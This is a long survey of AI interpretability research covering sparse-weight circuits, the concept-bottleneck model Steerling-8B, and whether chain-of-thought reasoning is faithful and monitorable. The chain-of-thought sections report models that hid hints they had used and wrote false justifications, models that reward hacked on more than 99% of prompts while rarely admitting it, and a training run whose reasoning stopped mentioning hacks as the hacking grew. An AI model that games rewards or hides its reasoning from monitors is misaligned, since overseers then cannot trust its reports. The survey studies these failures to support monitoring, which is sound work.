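One test used a nonsense task in which the correct next word was defined as "is" after a phrase containing a man's name and "when" after one containing a woman's name. The pruning algorithm found a circuit of about 30 nodes that got more than 95% of cases right. A sensible version of the task, with "he" and "she" as the answers, needed about ten nodes. Training would not have taught the model the nonsense rule, so the algorithm must have built the circuit from pieces that served other purposes.

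In another test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. Every pruning prompt had one man's name and one woman's name, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun that matched the first name or the one that didn't match the second. The original model gave the right pronoun a probability of 81% even when both names had the same gender, so it could not have been relying on the second name. Drori repeated the pruning 100 times from different starting points, and the pruning often found only a circuit that failed on these same-gender prompts.

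Drori set the removed activations to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues held them at their averages. Drori suggests in hindsight that averages might have given more faithful circuits. The circuit for matching a pronoun to a name would then have had about 100 nodes. Drori blames the pruning algorithm, not sparse training. A commenter on the post recommends random or adversarial ablation, which Bushnaq and colleagues adopted. Gao and colleagues write that they need a stricter test to be fully confident in their circuits.

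This criticism applies less to the long-list mistake than to the comparison of circuit sizes, because the researchers observed the mistake in the full model. If pruning finds circuits that are too small, the 16-fold difference in size might change under a stricter test.

### The price of sparse weights

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Graphics processors are efficient because they multiply large, regular blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros prevent this. Gao and colleagues struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights and do not expect the method to produce competitive models. Lipton's warning that a demand for transparency can make models less capable applies strongly here, unlike in the comparisons on tabular data.

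The researchers therefore tried to use a sparse model to explain a dense one. They took a finished dense model and trained a sparse model alongside "bridges", which translate each model's activations into the other's. They trained them so that a model combining layers from both would produce output close to the dense model's.

In one test, Gao and colleagues gave the sparse and dense models code with an opening double quotation mark. They set the sparse model's activation for quotation mark type to its value for a single mark, then used a bridge to translate the change to the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing with a single mark rose steeply. A similar test on whether a line should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

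These results suggest that the two models represent some of the same information, but do not show that they process it in the same way. A sparse model used like this is another stand-in for the dense model, so its readable weights cannot make the dense model's weights decomposable.

### Testing one weight at a time

Circuits cover only the tasks that researchers think of. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) introduces an automatic test of whether a single weight has an explanation across ordinary text. The test sets one weight to zero and records where the model's predictions change most. A language model then reads those passages and writes up to 100 short computer functions, each a rule for when the weight should matter (for example, at the words "import" and "from").

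A good description should apply where the weight has an effect and not apply where it has none. The researchers test both by restoring the weight only at certain tokens:

recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight restored where the description applies − normal loss) / D

inverse = 1 − (loss with the weight restored everywhere else − normal loss) / D

score = min(recovery, 1 − inverse)

D is the increase in loss from removing the weight completely. Suppose the normal loss is 2.000 and removal raises it to 2.010, so D is 0.010. Restoring the weight only where the description applies lowers the loss to 2.001, so recovery is 0.9. Restoring it only elsewhere lowers the loss to 2.008, so inverse is 0.2. The score is the smaller of recovery (0.9) and 1 minus inverse (0.8), which is 0.8.

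A weight passes if its best description scores at least 0.75 and applies to no more than half of all tokens. A random description that applies to half the tokens would score about 0.5, so vague descriptions do not pass easily. The strictest version of the test scores the description on ten new samples of text. The average score must reach 0.75 and be reliably higher than the score an uninterpretable weight would get.

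Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim applied the test to samples of nonzero weights from four models:

| Model | Same text | One new sample | Ten new samples (robust) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The fairest comparison is between Drori's two models, which have the same design and training text. Sparse training raised the robust rate from 1.5% to 9.6%. The four models ranked in the same order when different language models wrote the descriptions.

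The paper's abstract gives a higher range for sparse models, 12% to 31%, which matches none of these columns. An earlier abstract for the 2026 ICML conference, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives 17% to 35%, the results for one new sample. With a single sample, a weight that usually narrowly fails can pass by luck. The 12% to 31% range probably also comes from a looser count. It may refer to weights with a large effect on the loss, since the introduction gives 20% to 30% for those. The robust rates better indicate how many nonzero weights have a dependable description.

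The true share could be higher, because the functions can use only nearby tokens. For example, one weight in a sparse model makes a closing quotation mark less likely while a string is still open. A function limited to the current token scored −0.98 for this weight, but one that could also use up to eight previous tokens scored 0.83. Neither kind of function could explain a weight that responded to the subject of a paragraph.

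The test is also easier than what Lipton asked for, because it establishes when a weight matters, not what it does. Knowing that a weight matters at the word "import" does not show what it contributes to the prediction. For example, one neuron responds to numbers, and the descriptions of nine weights leading into it mention single digits, two-digit numbers, three-digit numbers and so on. This breakdown is useful, but it leaves out how the neuron's output affects later layers.

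Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim count zero weights as trivially interpretable. About 99% of the weights in the model from Gao and colleagues are zero, and by this count more than 99% of its weights have an explanation. But zero weights contribute nothing to the calculation, so decomposability depends on the nonzero weights, and 85% of those did not pass the robust test.

Some weights may have no useful purpose. The Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes its interpretability research, uses the term "interference weights" for connections that are irrelevant or harmful to a model's behaviour. The explanation for such a weight would be that it is a side effect of superposition. Lipton's definition leaves unclear whether that counts as an intuitive explanation. He illustrated the definition with simple models in which each weight connects a named variable to the outcome.

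### Built to be read, but interpreted afterwards

Gao and colleagues changed the training to make the model's workings easier to follow, and accepted a much less efficient model as a result. That puts weight-sparse transformers on the transparency side of the 2016 division. But their circuits become visible only after a pruning algorithm has searched the trained model and a researcher has worked out what the remaining nodes do. Both steps are post-hoc in the sense that they happen after training.

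The pneumonia model did not need these steps because each of its curves was assigned to a named variable before training. A neuron in a sparse transformer has no name until someone studies the code that activates it. Sparse training makes a correct explanation easier to find but doesn't provide one, so the resulting model is only partly inherently interpretable. Concept-based training tries to build in some of the names.

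In *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao calls interpretable pretraining "a downside of our approach", which the researchers accept because it makes the circuits so clean. On this view, a sparse model is mainly a tool for studying how transformers work.

VPD is post-hoc in timing because it starts from a finished model. But unlike a transcoder's features, its parts are the model's own weights in another form, and any combination of them is a possible setting of those weights. VPD is therefore closer to transparency than circuit tracing is, even though it relies on a large opaque network to decide which parts matter.

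Neither approach makes a whole language model simulatable, since even a million nonzero weights would be as unmanageable by hand as the million-variable linear model. Nor does either approach bring algorithmic transparency closer. Gao and colleagues, for example, found a programming error that made some weights drop to zero too abruptly midway through training. They left it in because correcting it seemed to make the models very slightly worse.

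## Steerling-8B, a language model trained to be interpretable

The builders of a concept bottleneck model choose a list of concepts before training, train the model to recognise them, and have it compute its answer from them. With weight-sparse transformers, researchers must instead name the model's parts after training. In 2026 the company Guide Labs applied the concept bottleneck idea to Steerling-8B, a language model with about 8 billion parameters. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) describes it as the largest publicly available language model that is interpretable by design.

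### Concepts between the input and the answer

Koh and colleagues introduced concept bottleneck models in 2020 for classification. The model works in two stages:

input → concepts → answer

A model of this kind might use a chest X-ray to estimate the probability that the lungs contain fluid, then predict pneumonia from a weighted sum of such estimates. Training requires correct answers for concepts such as fluid as well as for the diagnosis. A doctor who sees no fluid can set that estimate to zero and get a new prediction.

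No fixed list of concepts covers everything people write about, so in 2024 Ismail and colleagues added unnamed concepts, which the model learns for itself, to bottlenecks for generative models. Ismail later led the design of Steerling-8B's architecture, which *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes in full.

### A library of 33,732 concepts

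Guide Labs had to build its own list of concepts, since existing ones were too narrow or consisted of single words. The researchers split 6.6 million documents into 44 million short passages, and a language model tagged each passage with its topics, purpose and tone. They sorted the resulting 14 million different tags into 80,000 groups of similar meaning, discarded about 17,000 incoherent groups and merged near-duplicates. A language model wrote a name and a one-sentence description for each remaining group. Including short lists for tone, references to demographic groups and topics relevant to AI alignment, the full list has 33,732 concepts.

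The researchers then trained a smaller model to assign these concepts to text and ran it on about 11 billion passages. The resulting labels are rough. A language model rated how well they fitted passages held back from training, and the average was 2.94 out of 5, where 3 means the concept is moderately present.

A label applies to a whole passage, but Steerling-8B estimates concepts for each token. Training therefore combines the estimates into the probability that the concept appears at least once:

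passage probability = 1 − Π (1 − estimate for each token)

If the estimates for three tokens are 0.5, 0.2 and 0, the passage probability is 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.6. Training pushes this number towards 1 if the passage has the label and towards 0 otherwise.

### An exact sum with a remainder

Most of Steerling-8B is an ordinary transformer with 32 layers. It is a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in masked tokens and writes text in blocks of 64 tokens. After the last layer, a concept module splits the transformer's final list of activations, h, into three parts:

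h = Σ kᵢKᵢ + Σ uⱼUⱼ + ε

Here kᵢ is the estimated presence of named concept i, between 0 and 1, and Kᵢ is a list of numbers that represents the concept. uⱼ and Uⱼ are the equivalents for 101,196 unnamed concepts. The residual, ε, is what remains. In the finished model, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts are active for any token.

The output layer multiplies h by a list of weights, W, for each possible token to get that token's score. Because this step is linear, the score is also a sum:

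score = Σ kᵢ(Kᵢ · W) + Σ uⱼ(Uⱼ · W) + ε · W

Suppose that h is (3, 2) and the weights for the token "vet" are (2, 1). The score for "vet" is then 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 8. With two named concepts and one unnamed, it might divide like this:

| Part | Estimate | Representation | Share of h | Contribution to "vet" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 0.9 | (2, 1) | (1.8, 0.9) | 4.5 |
| Sport | 0.2 | (1, −1) | (0.2, −0.2) | 0.2 |
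| Unnamed concept | 0.5 | (1, 2) | (0.5, 1.0) | 2.0 |
| Residual | | | (0.5, 0.3) | 1.3 |
| Total | | | (3, 2) | 8.0 |

If someone sets the pets concept to zero and leaves the other parts alone, the score falls by exactly 4.5.

The sum would be exact even if the concepts were meaningless. If pets had the arbitrary representation (−1, 3), its contribution would become 0.9, but the residual's would rise to 4.9 and the total would still be 8. The error terms in Anthropic's attribution graphs guarantee a perfect match in the same way. When nobody edits a concept, the module only expresses h in a different form, so the model would produce the same text without it. Strictly speaking, Steerling-8B has no bottleneck, because information can bypass the concepts through the residual.

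Unlike an autoencoder added afterwards, the module affects how the model is trained. The researchers randomly dropped parts of the residual so that the model could not depend on it. They also penalised overlap between named and unnamed concepts. At first they fed the correct concept labels to the output layer in place of the model's own estimates, then gradually withdrew the labels.

They also tried a 1.5-billion-parameter model with no residual, which is a true bottleneck, but decided to keep the residual. Without it, accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short texts, levelled off at about 31%, compared with 36% with it.

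### Five conditions

Madsen and colleagues call a model inherently interpretable, for a given type of explanation, if its training procedure produces models that meet five conditions:

1. Nativeness: the variables in the explanation are part of the computation that produces the output.
2. Agreement: the explanation predicts how much the output will change after an intervention, to within a tolerance ξ.
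3. Validity: the interventions are of a kind the model met in training.
4. Interpretation: the human description of each variable is accurate.
5. Coverage: the variables account for at least a fraction ζ of the prediction, and the explanation reports the remainder.

The first three concern cause and effect inside the model, and the last two concern meaning. In the example, the predicted and actual changes are both 4.5, so they agree perfectly. The definition doesn't set values for ξ and ζ, so whether a model qualifies depends on how strictly the person applying it sets them.

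The researchers "do not claim that the entire model is human-understandable". The conditions guarantee answers to specified questions, such as how much a concept contributed to a word, but do not cover every neuron or attention head.

### What the concepts cost

Guide Labs trained Steerling-8B on 1.35 trillion tokens. The models it is compared with were released between 2023 and early 2025 and used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. The table gives average scores on seven tests for the base models and on six tests, some of them different, for the versions trained to follow instructions.

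| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6% | 33.6% |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2% | 27.9% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3% | 37.4% |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0% | 55.4% |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4% | |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8% | 54.7% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3% | 51.7% |

The researchers describe the base model as within about 10% of its peers on average, which is roughly right, but the gap grows to about 26% after instruction tuning. Steerling-8B leads the base versions of LLaMA2 and DeepSeek only when GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, is included, and trails both without it. Its GSM8K score rose from 14.0% to 44.4% after a late stage of training with extra mathematics.

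These comparisons can't separate any drop in performance caused by the concepts from the effect of less training, so the researchers trained smaller models with and without the concept module. They did this for both diffusion models and ordinary next-token predictors. According to their fitted curves, ten times as much computing power lowers the loss of next-token predictors by about 13% without the module and 15% with it. For diffusion models, the figures are 11% without it and 15% with it.

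This doesn't mean that concepts help large models. The library is the same size for every model, so the module takes up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest one and only 4% in Steerling-8B. The researchers point out that this handicaps the smallest concept models and makes progress at larger sizes look faster. They conclude that interpretability adds a small overhead that stays fixed as models grow.

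The conclusion is plausible but extends well beyond the experiments. The researchers write of three orders of magnitude of computing power, but the budgets they list for the small models span a factor of 17 without concepts and 31 with them. Steerling-8B used about 250 times the largest of these budgets. Its loss was 2.72, slightly worse than the 2.61 that their preferred curve predicted. The comparison does not include a matching 8-billion-parameter model without the module, which would be the best evidence.

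Interpretability also improved with scale on all four measures they chose. One measure is the overlap between named and unnamed concepts, where lower is better. Steerling-8B scored 1.55, which was better than the 2.16 predicted from computing power alone but worse than the 0.62 predicted by a second formula that fitted the small diffusion models more closely. Instruction tuning then raised the overlap to 2.86.

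### Whether the names fit

Guide Labs tested the library on people in two rounds. In the first, nine people saw lists of words that were unusually common in passages with a given label. They named each list, covering 100 concepts in all, and rated whether it formed a recognisable idea. They rated lists recognisable 55% of the time, borderline 27% and incoherent 17%.

In the second round, eight people rated possible names for 34 of the concepts without knowing who or what had written them. The library's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other participants and 2.72 or less for names borrowed from similar concepts. This is good evidence that the automatic names suit the text they came from. But the participants judged words from the training text, not the variables inside Steerling-8B, and those variables could have learned something different.

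The evidence for those variables comes from a language model, which rated how well each concept's name matched the tokens the concept promotes most. The average rating was 3.81 out of 5 after instruction tuning. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), the February release announcement, also reports that Steerling-8B can detect named concepts in new text with an AUC of 0.962.

The most important figure for coverage is the share of each prediction that comes from concepts. The announcement reported over 84%, and the later paper reports 87.6% for the base model and 89.3% after instruction tuning. These figures combine named and unnamed concepts. In the invented example, all concepts together supply 6.7 / 8, or 84%, but named concepts supply only 4.7 / 8, or 59%. The paper gives no separate figure for named concepts, so the published percentages are an upper limit on their share. Someone has to study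 an unnamed concept after training to find out what it means, as with an autoencoder's features.

### Opaque layers and hidden information

In 2024, Andreas Madsen and others objected to Rudin's case for inherently interpretable models on the grounds that many such networks are only partly interpretable. Madsen is now one of Steerling-8B's builders, but the objection applies to this model too. Its concept module can show that the concept of pets contributed 4.5 to the score for "vet", but the model uses 32 opaque layers to identify that concept in the text.

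The researchers reply, in part, that they never promised to explain those layers. They also offer a second kind of explanation, which scores how much each word of the prompt affected the output. Masked tokens appeared in the model's training text, so a mask can represent a missing word, a baseline that an ordinary next-token predictor lacks.

These scores come from integrated gradients, a method that gradually moves all the words from masked to present and adds up each word's effect along the way. A word's total can differ from the effect of masking that word alone. Suppose two words together add 8 to the output being explained, and neither adds anything alone. Masking either one removes all 8, but the method assigns 4 to each. The scores show which words the model is sensitive to, but not how it combines them.

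A third kind of explanation consists of retrieved training passages that resemble the output. Guide Labs' announcement described these passages as the data that drove the output. The paper claims only that they are similar to the output, since measuring a passage's real influence would take too much computation.

Another objection is that a concept can carry information beyond what its name describes, which is called leakage. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a sports concept that also encodes gender. If its estimate were usually 0.9 for men's matches and 0.7 for women's, the output layer could use the difference to help choose a pronoun. The contribution of "sports" would still be numerically correct, but a reader would misunderstand it.

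The concept labels and the early use of correct labels in place of the model's estimates make leakage less likely. But by the end of training the model used only its own estimates, so training it to predict text could still have added extra information to them. The rating of each concept's top tokens wouldn't reveal this, because it ignores how the estimates vary.

A reader of the announcement made a related objection in a forum post also titled *Steerling-8B*, arguing that training a model to match labelled concepts could make it look interpretable without those concepts affecting its decisions. The objection is overstated for a concept's direct effect, which follows from the arithmetic. It applies better to the wider claim that the concepts explain a decision, since the same information could also reach the output through unnamed concepts or the residual.

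The researchers reply to critics of inherent interpretability mainly by comparing it with reverse engineering, which they class as post-hoc. They argue that reverse engineering looks for structure that nothing in training encouraged. They also point out that, unlike an autoencoder's features, the named concepts and the rule for adding them up are the same in every model trained with their method. This makes explanations easier to compare, but in two such models the concept "pets" could still contribute very different amounts to the same word.

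### Changing the concepts

If the concepts drive the output, changing them should change the text predictably. Guide Labs tested this by adding a concept's representation to the activations in several later layers. A language model then rated, from 0 to 2, how strongly the text expressed the concept and how well it read. For comparison, the researchers put the concept's name and description in the prompt.

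| Method | Concept | Quality | Combined (harmonic mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting, before the late training stage | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Steering, before the late training stage | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Steering, after the late training stage | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Steering expressed the concepts more strongly than prompting did, but considerably reduced quality. At first it failed completely for about a third of the less common concepts, so the researchers added training to make the model respond to steering. The exact sum does not predict these results, because steering adds to an earlier layer, and the addition passes through opaque layers before it reaches the concept module.

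Most of the evidence for Steerling-8B comes from the company that built it. The main outside test, by Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, was unfavourable. They asked the model to identify urgent cases among 400 patient messages and short case descriptions, 144 of which involved a real hazard. They then altered the 20 named concepts most closely associated with each type of hazard. On the cases written by doctors, the results were:

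| Concepts set to zero | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Associated with the hazard | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Chosen at random | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |

The difference between the two rows was not statistically significant, so the chosen concepts gave no special control over the decision. But the model could barely tell hazards from harmless cases even before any changes, when it flagged 35% of the hazards and 30% of the harmless cases. The version available at the time had no instruction tuning, which probably made the triage task harder.

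Basu and colleagues' experiment is a reason to doubt that named concepts reliably control decisions, but it does not show that the concepts are inactive. The researchers suggest that the concepts contribute almost nothing to the model's computation, because 99.92% of the estimates were below 0.01. That still leaves about 27 of the 33,732 concepts active, close to the 32 that the design allows. The researchers also describe the whole concept library as medical, though medicine accounts for only about 8% of it.

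### A readable last step

Steerling-8B is not simulatable in Lipton's sense, since nobody could work through 8 billion parameters. If the contributions to one token's score were already known, a person could do the model's last step, adding up the contributions from 160 concepts and the residual, in about 13 minutes at five seconds per addition. Calculating those contributions by hand would take far longer.

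The model has no algorithmic transparency either. The researchers chose a schedule for masking text because it did slightly better in small trials. In the full run, the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by about a quarter from its peak, and they traced the drop to the schedule only after training had ended. Their scaling curves help forecast the loss, but they do not guarantee what training will produce.

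The claim that Steerling-8B is interpretable is closest to decomposability, applied to the final sum. Like the pneumonia model, it adds up named terms. A doctor can check a patient's age or temperature against the records, but Steerling-8B's terms are estimates from an opaque network. A reader can judge whether a passage is about pets, but cannot see how the network computed a score of 0.9 or whether that score also reflects something else. About a tenth of each prediction comes from the residual, and another share, whose size has not been published, comes from unnamed concepts.

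## Reasoning written by language models before they answer

Guide Labs had to build names for concepts into Steerling-8B, but most language models can produce explanations in ordinary sentences. Since late 2024, developers have trained many of them to write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Lipton classed text explanations as post-hoc. In his example, from Krening and colleagues, a second model explained the first model's choices. A reasoning model writes the text itself, before it gives its answer.

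### How written words enter the calculation

A language model adds each new token to the text and processes the longer text to choose the next one. If x is the question, f is the model and y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of its reasoning, then (ignoring the random element in choosing tokens)

y₁ = f(x)

y₂ = f(x, y₁)

answer = f(x, y₁, …, yₙ)

The reasoning is therefore an input to the answer, so deleting it can change what the model answers. Krening and colleagues, by contrast, could have deleted their second model without changing the first model's actions.

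Writing also lets a model do longer calculations. Each token passes through a fixed number of layers, and attention in each layer can use only what the layers below it computed for earlier tokens. Suppose a model has 40 layers and each can do one step of a calculation. If a problem has 100 steps and each needs the result of the one before, the model needs at least three passes, so it has to write down at least two intermediate results.

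*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak et al., 2025) presents written reasoning as an opportunity for safety, because a long enough calculation has to pass through text that people can read. But the question is also an input at every step, so information can go straight from the question to the answer without appearing in the reasoning, much as it can bypass Steerling-8B's concepts through the residual.

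### Changing the text to see if the answer changes

Suppose someone asks a model for 37 × 48 − 596. The model writes that 37 × 48 is 1,776, subtracts 596 and answers 1,180. A researcher can change 1,776 to 1,796 and let the model continue from there. If it now answers 1,200, the answer depends on the written product.

In other cases the answer does not depend on the written reasoning. A model asked for the capital of Australia might write a paragraph about why people often say Sydney, then answer Canberra. If it still answers Canberra when a researcher cuts the paragraph off after three words, the answer did not depend on the rest, even if the paragraph is true. An unchanged answer after the researcher adds a mistake to the paragraph is weaker evidence, since the model may have corrected the mistake.

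Researchers can also ask a model to explain an answer it has already given. Claude 3.5 Haiku had already answered 95 to 36 + 59 when it described carrying the 1, so editing that account could not have changed the answer. To check such an account, a researcher has to compare it with something else, such as the effect of interventions inside the model. These accounts are post-hoc explanations in Lipton's sense, even though the model that gave the answer also writes them.

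In 2023, Lanham and colleagues tested whether models' answers depended on their written reasoning by cutting the reasoning short, inserting mistakes, rewording it and replacing it with filler. The answers depended heavily on the reasoning for some tasks and little for others. On most tasks, larger models' answers depended on it less.

Even reasoning that the answer depends on can leave out something important. In the sum above, the text doesn't show how the model multiplied 37 by 48. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) distinguishes questions about process (which steps a model took) from questions about influence (why it gave a certain answer). It also replaces the usual division between necessary and unnecessary reasoning with several levels of necessity. A model ranking job applicants might need to write down a score for each one but might not mention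 that an applicant's name had affected the score.

### Hints that models used without saying so

Most tests of influence introduce a cause of the model's answer and check whether the reasoning mentions it. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave models a set of worked examples in which the right answer was always option (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, even when it was wrong. Their reasoning gave other grounds for the wrong answers and almost never mentioned the pattern. In another test, where the user suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points.

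Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (Chen et al., 2025) applied this idea to models trained to reason. The researchers asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. The six kinds of hint included a professor's opinion, an answer hidden in the question's metadata, and a message offering an answer obtained through unauthorised access. Among the cases where a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers counted how often its reasoning acknowledged the hint, and adjusted for switches that would have happened by chance.

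| Reasoning that acknowledged the hint | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|
| All six kinds | 25% | 39% |
| Hints involving cheating or unauthorised access | 20% | 29% |

Claude's reasoning averaged 2,064 tokens when it left out the hint and 1,439 when it mentioned the hint, so the omissions were not due to lack of space. Both models were also less likely to acknowledge hints on the harder of the two question sets.

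Chen and colleagues then trained Claude on difficult problems with a reward for correct answers, hoping that it would rely more on its written reasoning. Acknowledgement of hints rose at first but levelled off at 28% on the easier questions and 20% on the harder ones. They also trained models in six settings where a hint pointed to a wrong answer that earned the reward. Using such a hint is reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. The models learned to do it on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the six settings they admitted it less than 2% of the time. Some wrote false justifications for the wrong answer.

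These results are strong evidence about whether written reasoning reports what influenced an answer, but much weaker evidence about whether it reports the process that produced the answer. A model can follow a hint in a single step without writing anything, so the 25% figure does not show that three-quarters of a long written calculation is invented.

### A partial window or a plausible story

Madsen and colleagues group chains of thought with the methods that explain a model after training, and argue that the text may give a plausible reason unconnected to the computation behind the answer. This happened in the hint experiments when Claude switched to a professor's answer and justified it from the facts of the question. The justification would have misled a reader about why Claude chose that answer.

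Korbak and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, accept that reading a model's written reasoning misses some misbehaviour, but still recommend it alongside other safety methods. In a 2025 OpenAI experiment, described in Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026), a monitor checked whether a model was ending software tests early so that they appeared to pass. It caught 60% of cases from the model's actions alone and 95% when it could also read the reasoning.

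Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, also found that monitoring a model's reasoning works better than monitoring only its actions, and that longer reasoning is usually easier to monitor. The second finding seems to conflict with Chen and colleagues' finding that Claude's reasoning was longer when it left out the hint. But Guan and colleagues varied how much reasoning models did, whereas Chen and colleagues compared individual answers, and a difficult question might both lengthen the reasoning and lead Claude to leave out the hint.

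The two views are easier to reconcile if an admission of misbehavior in the reasoning counts as stronger evidence than the absence of one. If a model writes that it will end the tests early and then does so, the text is good evidence about what it is doing, but text with nothing suspicious in it is weak evidence that nothing suspicious happened. Researchers at Anthropic investigating sabotage by AI models similarly treat reasoning transcripts with caution and compare them with nearby runs and with ablations.

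### Reasoning that stays unwritten

The partial-window view depends on models needing to write out their reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines two abilities that could weaken this view. One is reasoning without writing anything down. The other, controllability, is following instructions about what the written reasoning should show. Models that predict text better after their initial training also reason better without writing, and some changes in architecture also improve this ability. Later training by reward, and training on text written by other models, can increase controllability.

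Because layers limit the steps a model can perform for each token, its architecture affects how much reasoning it has to write down. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) gives the example of a looped transformer, which sends activations through the same layers several times. If the 40-layer model above ran its layers three times for each token, it would have 120 steps available and could finish the 100-step problem without writing down any intermediate results.

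Findings differ on how well language models can control the reasoning they write. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that leading models were surprisingly bad at this, and that more training after the initial stage made them worse. By November the company had found that such training can also make them better. In *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a series of forum posts, Cheng (2026) points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had very strong control over its reasoning, which nobody knew at its release because the benchmark for measuring it did not yet exist.

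UK AISI, a British government institute, reaches a similar overall conclusion in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). It tested models before release and found that several of the properties that make them monitorable are weakening, some faster than it expected.

OpenAI's two measures, which it calls imperfect, assess ability. A model that can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning may still write an accurate account of it, just as a person who can add in their head may still use paper. But when the model doesn't need the text to solve the problem, it can reach the right answer even if the text is uninformative.

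### A training penalty that reached the reasoning

Google accidentally ran something close to a test of Lipton's warning that explanations tuned to please people can mislead them. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning. The model could therefore avoid the penalty either by not taking shortcuts or by not writing about them.

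Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Cheng quotes, gives the results. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of reward hacking in solutions (start = 100) | 100 | 126 |
| Hacking-related terms in the reasoning (start = 100) | 100 | 39 |
| Share of reward hacks the reasoning did not mention | 11.2% | 36.4% |

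Anyone judging the model by its reasoning would have seen a large improvement while its solutions were getting worse. If the signs in the first row rise in proportion to the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number of silent ones roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46.

The same arithmetic gives a smaller change in the number of hacks the model mentioned, from about 89 to 80. The use of hacking-related terms fell far more steeply. The model may have described its hacks more briefly or in blander words, or written less about hacks it considered and rejected.

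In a comparable run where the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the change, although it compares only two runs. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists several ways that reasoning can stop being informative. One can happen without any penalty on the reasoning, because the same model writes both the reasoning and the graded answer, so training the answer can change both. In Google's comparison run, any such spillover was too small to reduce the mentions noticeably.

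The result supports Lipton's warning, although he was thinking of false reasons and Google's figures measure omitted ones. An omission is harder for a reader to catch than a false reason, because the text contains nothing to check.

A different training target can instead make reasoning easier to monitor. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) rewarded models when their reasoning had high mutual information with their output, meaning that knowing the reasoning greatly reduces uncertainty about the output. This improved monitoring in all three models they tried it on, whose reasoning had become harder to monitor. One had learned to compress its reasoning, another had learned to hide things from a monitor, and the third had changed after training on synthetic documents.

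So tuning an explanation is not harmful in itself, if the target is its connection to the model's behaviour rather than its appeal. Mutual information is still a limited target. For example, Claude's explanation that it carried the 1 predicts its answer of 95 perfectly, but misdescribes how Claude adds.

### Models that describe another model's activations

Krening and colleagues trained their second model to imitate human players' explanations, so its training never compared its sentences with the first model's internal state. Newer systems still use two models but change what the second one learns from.

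In *LatentQA* (December 2024), Pan and colleagues recorded activations from a language model that had been told, for example, to talk like a pirate. They inserted the activations into a second model and trained it to answer questions about the first model's instructions, which it could not see. The researchers knew the instructions, so they could mark each answer right or wrong.

Karvonen and colleagues extended this training to a wider mix of tasks in *Activation Oracles* (2025), then tested the resulting model on others trained to conceal information. One of these had learned to give clues to a word without saying it. The newly trained model had to name the word from the other model's activations, although its training had included no such models. This is a demanding check because the researchers planted the secret and know the correct answer. Across four tests of this general kind, the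 method matched or beat earlier ways of reading a model's internals.

A correct answer shows at most that the activations contain the information. Madsen and colleagues point out that a probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, can find information that the model never uses. The same applies to a second model that answers in sentences, and a capable language model might also correctly guess information that the activations lack.

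*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), by Li, Guo and colleagues, examines more directly what a model uses to produce its output. The researchers replaced activations inside a model, recorded whether its output changed, and trained language models to predict the results in words. They could then check each explanation against the result of an actual intervention. Models explained themselves better than other models explained them, even when the other model was more capable. But the method can check only the kinds of statement that researchers already know how to test by experiment.

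Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2026, do not need known answers. One language model describes a list of activations in words, and another tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. This resembles a sparse autoencoder, with sentences in place of the long list of features.

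A good reconstruction shows that the description carries information about the activations, but not that every sentence in it is true. A false detail may not affect the reconstruction, and the two models could come to use certain phrases as a private code that means something else to a human reader. A description can also distinguish one state of a model from many others without explaining how the model got into that state or what it does next, a difficulty named in the title of *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026).

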